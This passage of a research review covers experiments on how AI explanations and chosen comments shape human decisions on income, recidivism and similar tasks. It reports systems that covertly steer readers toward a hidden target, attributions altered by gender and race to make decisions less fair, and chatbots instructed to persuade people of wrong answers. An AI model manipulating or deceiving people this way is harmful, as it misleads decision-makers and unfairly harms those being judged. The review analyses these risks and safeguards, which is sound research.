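| Target agreed with the forest | 66% | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| Target differed from the forest | 5% | 11% | 23% | 15% |
| Forest was right | 59% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Forest was wrong | 25% | 21% | 38% | 37% |

The choice of comments closely followed the target decision. The gap is narrower in the last two rows because the target is sometimes wrong. The mix of comments therefore reflected the system's estimate of whether the forest was right. Li and colleagues don't mention telling participants this.

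Even participants who knew the selection rule could not have relied only on whether the first comment supported the forest's recommendation. If the forest was right on 760 of 1,000 income cases, the first comment would support 448 of the 760 correct recommendations and 60 of the 240 wrong ones. The forest would be right 88% of the time when the first comment supported it and 63% of the time when it did not. For recidivism, the figures are 69% and 56%. Someone who overruled the forest whenever the first comment did not support it would therefore be right less often than someone who always followed it. To benefit, people had to use other information, such as later comments, what the comments said, or their own knowledge.

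### Two explanations for the better decisions

The comments may have helped people think. A participant who accepts a prediction of "above $50,000" without much thought may not have noticed that the person is divorced and younger than most. A comment on either fact gives the participant a reason to reconsider, and they can still reject the comment. On this view, the algorithm helps by directing people to relevant information.

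The comments may instead have pushed people towards an answer the system already had. The algorithm scores each comment only by how far it is expected to move the participant towards the target, not by whether it is true, important or representative of the evidence. Li and colleagues themselves describe the method as nudging. They argue that knowing how far a comment will move people matters more for improving accuracy than the comment's precise content.

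The figures in the table fit both explanations. Part of the difference between cases may come from the cases themselves, because the target probably differs from the forest more often when many facts count against the recommendation. If six of GPT-4's seven comments contradict the forest, showing three of those gives a fair impression of the evidence. If only three contradict it, showing just those three hides the four that don't. Li and colleagues analyzed only the comments the algorithm showed, so readers can't tell from the table which situation was more common.

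Li and colleagues' data could provide a further test without new participants. Readers should resist some of the wrong targets if the comments help them think, but move towards wrong targets about as readily as right ones if the comments merely push them. The researchers divide their results by whether the forest was right, but not by whether the target was, so they measure overreliance on the forest but not on the target.

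This matters to an organization that relies on a person to check its AI. A loan officer who reads chosen comments may overrule the forest more often when it is wrong, but mostly when a second algorithm has already decided against it. When both algorithms are wrong, the comments make the loan officer less likely to notice.

### The condition that would tell them apart

A direct test would add a condition that the main experiment lacked, in which people see the target itself. One group would see the forest's recommendation with a plain statement such as "A second estimate gives a 70% chance that this person earns less than $50,000". Another group would see the same statement with the chosen comments.

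The target's accuracy would be an important benchmark for this test. Li and colleagues say that it was higher than the forest's, and the table allows a rough estimate of how much higher. Suppose that the support rate of first comments depends only on whether the target agrees with the forest. If x is the share of right income recommendations with which the target agreed, then

66x + 5(1 − x) = 59

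which gives x = 0.885. The same equation with 25 on the right gives 0.328 for wrong recommendations. The target is right when it agrees with a right recommendation or differs from a wrong one, so its accuracy is 0.76 × 0.885 + 0.24 × 0.672, or about 83%. The figures for all comments, which give more weight to cases with many comments, imply 77%. For recidivism, the two estimates are 66% and 63%. The target may therefore have been clearly better than the forest on income and only slightly better on recidivism.

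If people did as well with the plain statement as with the chosen comments, an organization could show the statement and would not need to influence anyone covertly. Better results with the comments would be harder to interpret, because the comments might help people recognize wrong targets, or people might ignore a bare probability and respond to prose. To separate these possibilities, researchers could calculate how well people discriminate between right and wrong targets. Comments that inform should improve this discrimination, while comments that only persuade should raise agreement with both kinds of target by similar amounts.

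An experiment with chatbots suggests that persuasion could be a large part of the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then received advice on five of them. Students had originally answered the last of these five correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, but the AI always recommended the wrong answer. A one-line hint naming that answer persuaded 17% of students to switch, while a conversation with the AI persuaded 42%.

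Every switch on that question was a mistake, so the extra words made people less accurate. The chatbot is only loosely comparable to GPT-4's comments, because it could reply to objections and had instructions to persuade with any argument, true or false. Still, the result shows that language can sway people more than a bare answer does, for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### The same method with other goals

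The algorithm would work the same way with a target chosen to serve someone else's interests. Li and Yin demonstrated this with feature attributions in the same study that tested whether altered attributions could improve accuracy. In a separate part, they set the target by gender on the income task (high income for every man, low income for every woman) and by race on the recidivism task (reoffending for every Black defendant, no reoffending for every white defendant).

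Li and Yin randomly assigned participants to see either the altered attributions or ordinary ones from SHAP or LIME, with the AI's predictions unchanged. They measured unfairness partly by the difference in false positive rates between groups. On the recidivism task, a false positive is a prediction that a defendant will reoffend when the defendant does not. If participants made this mistake for 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 25% of the white defendants who did not, the difference would be 15 percentage points.

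By this measure, altered attributions made decisions significantly less fair on both tasks. On the task of judging whether a text was biased, they increased the difference in false negatives. The effect on judgments of toxic text was not significant. Li and Yin needed data from only about 80 participants on each of the income and recidivism tasks to build their models of how people respond.

Participants rated the altered attributions about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Ratings were also similar when Li and Yin altered the attributions to improve accuracy, so the ratings don't show whether an alteration was meant to help or harm. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the survey asked what participants thought of the explanations, not whether they suspected tampering.

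Written explanations can mislead in a similar way. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's judgment of each item and could revise their rating. About half of the judgments were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "true" or "false", while others also read an explanation written by GPT-3.

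| Effect of deliberately wrong feedback on belief ratings | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations increased the harm from a wrong label by a little under half for both kinds of headline. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones. This second analysis was not planned, and the difference may arise because honest feedback often agrees with what a reader already believes, which leaves less room for change.

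The results for headlines are more secure than those for trivia, where at least one statement seems to be mislabeled. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

People were less easily misled about false headlines when the AI's explanation was logically invalid, meaning that the explanation could be true even if the AI's judgment was false. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognize invalid explanations. Such training would help little with income profiles, because even an honest comment on a profile can't prove what the person earns.

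### Whether feedback protects people

People who learn the correct answers afterwards might notice that an adviser is misleading them. Jones and colleagues tested this by having the AI argue for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many students abandoned a correct answer on the fifth question.

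| Earlier advice | Feedback | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust an AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed that AI about as often as the one with a perfect record (the difference between 48% and 38% was not significant). In an earlier experiment, which used questions people had little confidence about, people without feedback agreed 89% of the time with an AI that had been wrong four times out of four and 90% of the time with one that had always been right.

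Feedback also had a drawback. Among students who talked with the AI that had always been right, 67% followed its first mistake when they had received feedback, compared with 38% when they had not. Each group had only about 50 people, and Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison. But it makes sense that confirming good advice would leave people less prepared for bad advice. Chosen comments would create the same risk if their target was right most of the time, since most of the feedback would encourage trust.

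An adviser that is always wrong is also unusually easy to recognize. In a later experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues compared an AI that had been right on all four earlier questions with one that had been right on two. On the fifth question, participants agreed with the first AI 90% of the time and with the second 55% of the time, even though the second had done no better than a coin toss. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their narratives still increased agreement with wrong predictions.

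People also find it hard to tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback noticed that the consistently wrong AI made many errors. On a seven-point scale, they rated it about equally likely to have been mistaken (5.7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9), although only the second was true. The cause would be even harder to identify with chosen comments. If the comments lead a loan officer to reject a correct recommendation, the officer may blame the forest, GPT-4 or their own judgment, without knowing that an algorithm chose the comments.

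### Fairness to the people being judged

The comments selected most often for income raise a fairness problem, even when the algorithm aims for accuracy. To increase agreement with a prediction of "above $50,000", it most often chose comments saying that a professional occupation, being male and working in the private sector might make a high income more likely. To reduce agreement, it most often chose comments on below-average age, being divorced and below-average education.

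Suppose a man and a woman have otherwise identical profiles, both earn more than $50,000, and the forest predicts this for both. If the target is also "above" for both, the algorithm can use the comment that men are more likely to have high incomes to support the man's case, but not the woman's. The decision about her then depends on the remaining comments, and if those are less persuasive, more people will wrongly conclude that she earns less than $50,000.

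Such a comment may be statistically correct and improve accuracy overall. But a system that increases the influence of sex or marital status could be unacceptable in a real decision, and United States law bars lenders from discriminating on either ground. The reader model also learns which comments influenced earlier participants, so if they held a stereotype about divorced people, the algorithm can learn to use it.

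The list doesn't show how strong this effect was. Comments about men and private-sector jobs may rank high partly because many people in the data are men or work in the private sector. Each person's profile also included their sex, so the forest and the participants had that information even without a comment. Removing comments about sex and marital status from the selection would be easy, but both would remain in the profile, and comments on occupation could still favor men if men more often hold the jobs in question.

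The algorithm's benefits held across demographic groups of participants, but this doesn't show whether those participants judged men and women, or Black and white defendants, equally well. Answering that requires error rates for each group of people being judged. Li and Yin calculated these rates when they deliberately made decisions less fair, but when they altered attributions to improve accuracy, they reported only accuracy and reliance.

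### Defending the method and making it safer

A defender of the algorithm can point out that every display selects what people see. A screen with only the recommendation omits all the evidence against it, and random order and importance order also put some comments first. If some selection is unavoidable, choosing comments to make decisions more accurate seems better than choosing them arbitrarily. Participants could also disagree with any comment and made the final decision themselves.

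This is a good argument for choosing comments carefully, but a weaker one for concealing how they were chosen. Car buyers treat a salesperson's list of a car's merits differently from an independent inspector's, even if both lists are true, because they know what each list is for. Participants didn't know what the chosen comments were for. Whoever sets the target also decides whether to aim for accuracy. A lender could aim for profitable loans instead, and the borrower's profile and the comments on the screen might look just as reasonable.

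Li and colleagues propose protecting such systems against tampering, restricting access to data about how people respond, and monitoring decisions for unusual patterns. The first two measures would help against outsiders but not against an operator with a bad target. Monitoring could miss steering that was present from the start, because there would be no earlier pattern to compare it with. Showing randomly chosen comments in a small share of cases would provide that comparison and help keep the reader model up to date. Li and colleagues did not test any of these safeguards.

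To end the concealment, the screen could state that an algorithm chose the comments because it estimates that the recommendation is probably wrong. If the comments still improved people's decisions, the benefit would not depend on concealment. A general warning discloses less, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a persistent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance on an LLM. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but the consistently wrong AI still persuaded most of those who had little confidence and no feedback. Their experiment had no group without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped.

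Another safeguard would be to show the strongest comment on each side. The reader model could find the comment that most increases agreement with the recommendation and the one that most reduces it. Every case would have one comment for and one against, so the mix would no longer reveal the system's estimate. If people remained as accurate as with the original algorithm, the content of the comments must have been helping them. If the improvement disappeared, it had probably come from the one-sided selection. The all-at-once condition is only a rough substitute for this test, because it did not pick out the strongest comments.

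Auditing outcomes would show whom the system harms, whatever the cause. An auditor would need a record of each case's target, comments, final decision and later outcome. The audit would need about 1,300 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two groups with error rates around 30%. Some outcomes would never appear in the record. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it rejected would have, so the audit would miss wrongful rejections, which are among the errors that a comment about divorce could cause.

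## Other ways to adapt what people are shown

Li and colleagues' algorithm chooses comments by predicting how an average reader will respond to them. Researchers have also adapted advice to what people consider relevant, to whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and to which kind of help has worked before. The main experiments on these three ideas, from 2023 and 2024, used highlighted words, feature weights or short handwritten sentences instead of LLM commentary. A method from 2026 trains an LLM to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions.

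### The person's own reasons

People explaining something usually mention only the reasons that matter to the listener. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this habit to AI advice. Participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They saw predictions from a language model that was right on 85.2% of test reviews. For each review, LIME picked the ten words that counted most in the prediction, and the screen highlighted them in blue (positive) or red (negative).

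Some of the highlighted words, such as "masterpiece", describe a movie, but others, such as "this" and "to", do not. Lai and colleagues had people judge the relevance of words in ten sample reviews, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict which words those people would consider relevant in new reviews. The screen showed the other highlighted words in gray, so readers could still see that the AI had used them.

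In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group had listed relevant words themselves, another had agreed or disagreed with the AI's highlighted words, and a control group saw the original highlighting. Accuracy (p = 0.09) and overreliance (p = 0.06) did not differ significantly between the groups. The people who made their own lists tended to do worst, perhaps because they supplied only about 11 different words each, mostly positive ones, while those who responded to the AI's words endorsed about 52. As a result, the system often grayed out useful words such as "best" for the people who made their own lists.

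The second study, with 161 people, used one model for everyone, based on a majority vote of the people who had responded to the AI's words. Two groups judged the same 20 reviews as before. Two other groups judged reviews drawn at random for each person, again with half of the predictions wrong. The table gives the results for the random reviews. Its first row follows from the other figures that Lai and colleagues report.

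| | Original highlighting | Selective highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |

Discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Because the AI was right on half of these reviews, better discrimination accounts for the whole seven-point gain. If the AI had its usual accuracy of 85.2% and people behaved the same way, the gain would be about three points, from 88% to 91%.

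On the fixed set of 20 reviews, selective highlighting again produced no significant gain, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues consider this set misleading because participants in the first study had made most of their mistakes on two of its reviews. The random samples deserve more weight because they drew on about 74 wrong predictions rather than ten. But the fixed reviews came from the same test set, so the benefit seems to depend on which reviews people see. Lai and colleagues analyzed the two samples separately and did not test whether the effects differed by more than chance.

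The highlighting suggests why the method could work. When the AI was wrong, only 35.9% of the highlighted words in the random reviews supported the correct answer. Graying out irrelevant words raised this share to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share hardly changed (77.7% and 79.2%). Using people's knowledge of which words matter removed some of the noise that misled the AI, without estimating the right answer for each review.

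Lai and colleagues doubt this would happen if the people supplying the judgments knew little about the task. Most people know that the word "this" is not a criticism, but they may not know which facts about a defendant predict reoffending. Graying out the comments they consider irrelevant could hide a relevant one.

### Who is more likely to be right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated for each case whether the participant or the AI was more likely to be right. They used the income task with five features, and a recommending model whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In a small preliminary study, people's own confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

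Each participant first judged 20 profiles without help. From these answers, the system derived if-then rules that imitated the participant's decisions, and the participant could edit them. For a new profile, the system found the ten most similar people whose incomes it knew, and checked how often the participant's rules would have judged them correctly:

estimated chance = average over the ten people of [ w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5 ], with w = 2 / (2 + d)

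Here c is 1 if the rules give the right answer for that person and 0 if they don't, and d measures how different that person is from the new profile. The less similar the people are to the new profile, the closer the estimated chance is to 0.5. For example, if the rules are right about eight of the ten people and d is 1 for all of them, then w is 2/3 and the estimated chance is 0.70. If all ten were identical to the new profile, it would be 0.80.

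Ma and colleagues tested their method with 30 people. In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time. Following the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% was right in 66.7% of these cases.

The main experiment, with 289 people in the analysis, used the estimates in three ways. One version displayed both chances on gauges, with a sentence identifying the higher one. Another had people answer before seeing the recommendation if their own chance was higher. The last hid the recommendation in those cases and showed only LIME's explanation.

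| What people saw | Correct decisions | Accuracy compared with AI confidence only | Wrong advice followed, compared with AI confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | Not listed | Not applicable |
| Recommendation and AI confidence only | 72.0% | | |
| Both chances displayed | 75.8% | p = 0.078 | Lower, p = 0.07 |
| Order changed | 76.7% | p = 0.027 | Lower, p = 0.017 |
| Recommendation sometimes hidden | 75.4% | p = 0.078 | Lower, p < 0.001 |

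The AI was right on 70% of the cases, so all three versions had higher averages than either the AI or people alone. A rough test based on the reported averages and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.04, 0.015 and 0.06 for the advantage over people alone, in the order of the table. How often people followed right advice did not change significantly, so overreliance fell without a measurable rise in underreliance. But everyone judged the same 20 cases, and the results for wrong advice depend on only six errors. Another set of cases could give a different result, as the movie reviews showed.

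The version with gauges is especially relevant to the worry that chosen comments steer people covertly, because it openly showed people when the AI was less likely to be right than they were. People who saw it did about as well as those who saw either of the two less explicit versions, though with fewer than 60 people per group, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of less than four points. Being open about the estimates also has a limit, because people may not believe them. Of the 59 people who saw the gauges, 19 said they followed whichever chance was higher and 15 said they ignored the numbers. When asked how they perceived the estimates, 14 expressed doubt that a system could judge their ability.

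Hiding the recommendation had a clearer drawback. When the system favored the person over the AI but the AI was right, people who couldn't see the recommendation did worse than people in the other two versions.

The preparation is demanding for each user, but editing the rules may be unnecessary. The rules predicted 80.7% of people's later decisions with editing and 77.5% without it, and the difference was not significant. A bank could perhaps skip the editing and derive the rules from a loan officer's past decisions, provided the officer made them without the AI.

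### Which kind of help has worked before

A system can also learn from records of past decisions when to give a recommendation, an explanation or nothing. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. They made some decisions with no help, some with only an explanation (such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"), some with a recommendation and an explanation, and some with a button that revealed both.

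They first assigned these four kinds of help largely at random to 142 people, who made 24 decisions each. Reinforcement learning then estimated which kind worked best in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the type of question, whether the AI was right, two measures of the person's knowledge, and the person's "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. For each situation s and kind of help a, the method keeps a value Q and updates it after every recorded decision:

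Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward r is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, s′ is the next situation, α sets the size of each update, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To improve immediate accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set γ to zero. Q for each kind of help in each situation then moves towards the share of correct decisions people made with it, and the system offers the help with the highest Q. The 3,408 recorded decisions cover 256 combinations of situation and help, an average of about 13 each.

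Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the resulting policy, a rule that assigns a kind of help to each situation. People with high and low need for cognition both made more accurate decisions with it than when they always received a recommendation and explanation. In the larger experiment, the policy also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help. Teams of a person and the AI significantly outperformed the AI alone only among people with high need for cognition in the first experiment (75% against 71.4%) and only among people with low need for cognition in the second (77% against 73.3%).

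These gains are probably larger than a real system could achieve, because the policy had access to the correct answers. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to avoid confounding factors. The policy improved accuracy mainly by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which a bank or a court could not do reliably.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI is right 71.4% of the time, and people follow 85% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Without advice, these people are right 59% of the time.

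| Advice that the system hides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| All wrong advice and no right advice | 77.6% |
| 70% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice | 70.4% |

A system that hides advice it judges to be wrong would leave people worse off than hiding nothing if it judged right and wrong advice correctly 70% of the time. Right advice is much more common than wrong advice, so even a modest rate of false alarms hides a lot of right advice. Choosing which comments to show is less drastic, because people still see the recommendation.

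*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that changes its behavior when a user's trust rises above or falls below a threshold. The assistant could observe trust without having the correct answer. When trust is low, for example, it adds information supporting its recommendation. This could correct a habit of dismissing advice, but it would also give a distrustful loan officer who is about to reject a wrong recommendation more reasons to accept it.

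### Training an LLM on people's decisions

The algorithm by Li and colleagues can only choose among comments GPT-4 has already written. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the LLM that writes them. Their participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Each text came with a list of features to look for but no recommendation, because Shu and colleagues wanted people to evaluate the text themselves.

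They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, using lists written by three leading LLMs. Only 51.3% of the decisions were correct. People answered "human" for 61.2% of the human texts and 58.8% of the AI texts, so they could barely tell the two apart with these explanations.

Shu and colleagues used the decisions to build a reader model, which predicts a reader's answer from the text and the list. It correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions on texts it had not seen before. Always predicting "human" would have been correct about 60% of the time, and they estimated that a model that doesn't know who is answering could get at most 72.9% right. They had over thirty times as many decisions as Li and colleagues had for the income task.

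The LLM, Qwen 3.6, then wrote eight lists for each training text. The reader model estimated the chance q that someone reading a given list would answer correctly, which determined the reward:

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.89 when q is 0.9, 0.31 when q is 0.5 and −1.30 when q is 0.1. A misleading list therefore lowers the reward more than a good one raises it. Training made the LLM more likely to write lists like those that scored above the average of the eight. It also penalized length and moving too far from the original model.

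In a randomized experiment, people who read the new lists were right 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12 percentage points more often than people who read explanations from the comparison methods. One of those methods trained the LLM to identify the texts correctly itself, and another trained it to write explanations that an LLM judge preferred. Training for either goal evidently did not produce the explanations that helped people most.

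Shu and colleagues criticize earlier methods, including Li and Yin's, for moving people towards a chosen response without improving their understanding. Their own reward has a similar weakness, since it depends only on whether the reader is expected to answer correctly. An LLM that recognizes a text as AI-written can list features typical of AI writing, and the reader may infer the verdict from the list even when the recommendation is left out. Shu and colleagues also report that LLMs are good at detecting AI text on their own, so a plain verdict might have helped people more than the cues did.

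### The present decision or lasting skill

People who make better decisions with help on the screen haven't necessarily learned anything. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance on a single answer from long-term dependence, in which people substitute an AI for their own judgment and may lose the skill to decide without it. Calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider less worrying because calculators are highly reliable and the lost skill is narrow. Neither reason applies to a system that is often wrong and supports judgment in general.

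Buçinca and colleagues trained a second policy to improve skill directly, rewarding it when people answered later questions correctly without AI help. In the first experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more with this policy than with the policy trained for immediate accuracy (p = 0.02), but not significantly more than people who always received a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, learning did not differ significantly between the policies.

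That experiment also compared two fixed kinds of help. People with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations (p = 0.04), but they also overrelied more on the AI (p = 0.04). This is partly because, when the AI was wrong, its explanation still contained a true fact, such as that running allows a high intensity, even if the fictional person mainly wanted to become more flexible. Participants could learn something about running and still choose the wrong exercises. A comment on education could likewise teach someone about the labor market while misleading them about the man from sales.

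Choosing what helps most now can also limit what people learn later. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) studies this mathematically for an assistant that recommends which tests to consider to someone such as a doctor learning to diagnose pneumonia. The best policy varies the tests at first and then settles on a fixed set. How long the assistant should vary them depends on how strongly the test results are correlated. An assistant that offers too little variety can do arbitrarily worse than one that starts with more. The algorithm by Li and colleagues has no initial period of variety, so if comments on divorce usually sway people most, a loan officer may see them constantly and learn little about the other facts.

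### Disagreements and questions

The person can also determine the topic more directly. In Deliberative AI, a 2025 design, the person and the AI discuss the points where they disagree. If a participant thinks the man's 50-hour week matters more than his education and the AI weighs them the other way round, the discussion would start there. This doesn't require a reader model, because the participant's stated reasons show where the two disagree.

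Chiang and colleagues introduced an LLM devil's advocate in 2024 that is designed to object. Its objections can bring up a fact that everyone has overlooked. But because it objects in every case, an objection doesn't indicate that the recommendation is wrong, and people would have to judge how strong each one is. A conversation can also spread errors, as happened when students abandoned correct answers after talking with a chatbot.

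TalkToModel, a dialogue system by Slack and colleagues, answers people's questions about a model in ordinary language. Someone who doubted the forecast for the man from sales could ask whether it would change if he worked 30 hours a week. Answering that properly requires running the recommending model again.

Such systems help only people who ask. When Buçinca and colleagues offered advice behind a button, people with high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time and those with low need for cognition 21% of the time. A person who feels sure of a wrong answer has even less reason to ask. Comments chosen for these people reach them without any effort, but give them less control over what they read.

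### What each method requires and changes

The methods with experimental results described here differ in what they need and in how much of the selection people can see.

| Method | Needed beforehand | What people can see of the selection | Aim | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm by Li and colleagues | 600 to 675 decisions with comments, plus unaided decisions | Only the chosen comments | Present decision | Fell on both tasks |
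| Lai and colleagues | People's judgments of words in ten reviews | The rejected words, in gray | Present decision | Fell with random reviews but not with the fixed set |
| Ma and colleagues | 20 unaided decisions from each user, plus similar cases with known answers | The estimates in one version, a changed order or missing advice in the others | Present decision | Fell significantly in two of three versions |
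| Buçinca and colleagues | 3,408 decisions, and whether the AI is right in each new case | The changing form of help | Present decision, skill or both | The accuracy policy often withheld wrong advice |
| Shu and colleagues | 21,263 decisions on texts of known origin | Only the finished list | Present decision | No recommendation to follow |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the methods, because the tasks, the AI's accuracy and the comparison groups all differ. A positive result would also be more impressive if such attempts usually failed or had no effect. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, who may gain more from help than an experienced loan officer would.

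The method by Ma and colleagues would be the easiest to compare directly with chosen comments, since both have reduced overreliance on the income task. One group could read the comments the algorithm picks, and another could see the two estimated chances on gauges. If the gauges worked as well, a bank using them would need 20 unaided decisions from each loan officer, but it could tell officers exactly why it was advising them to doubt the AI.
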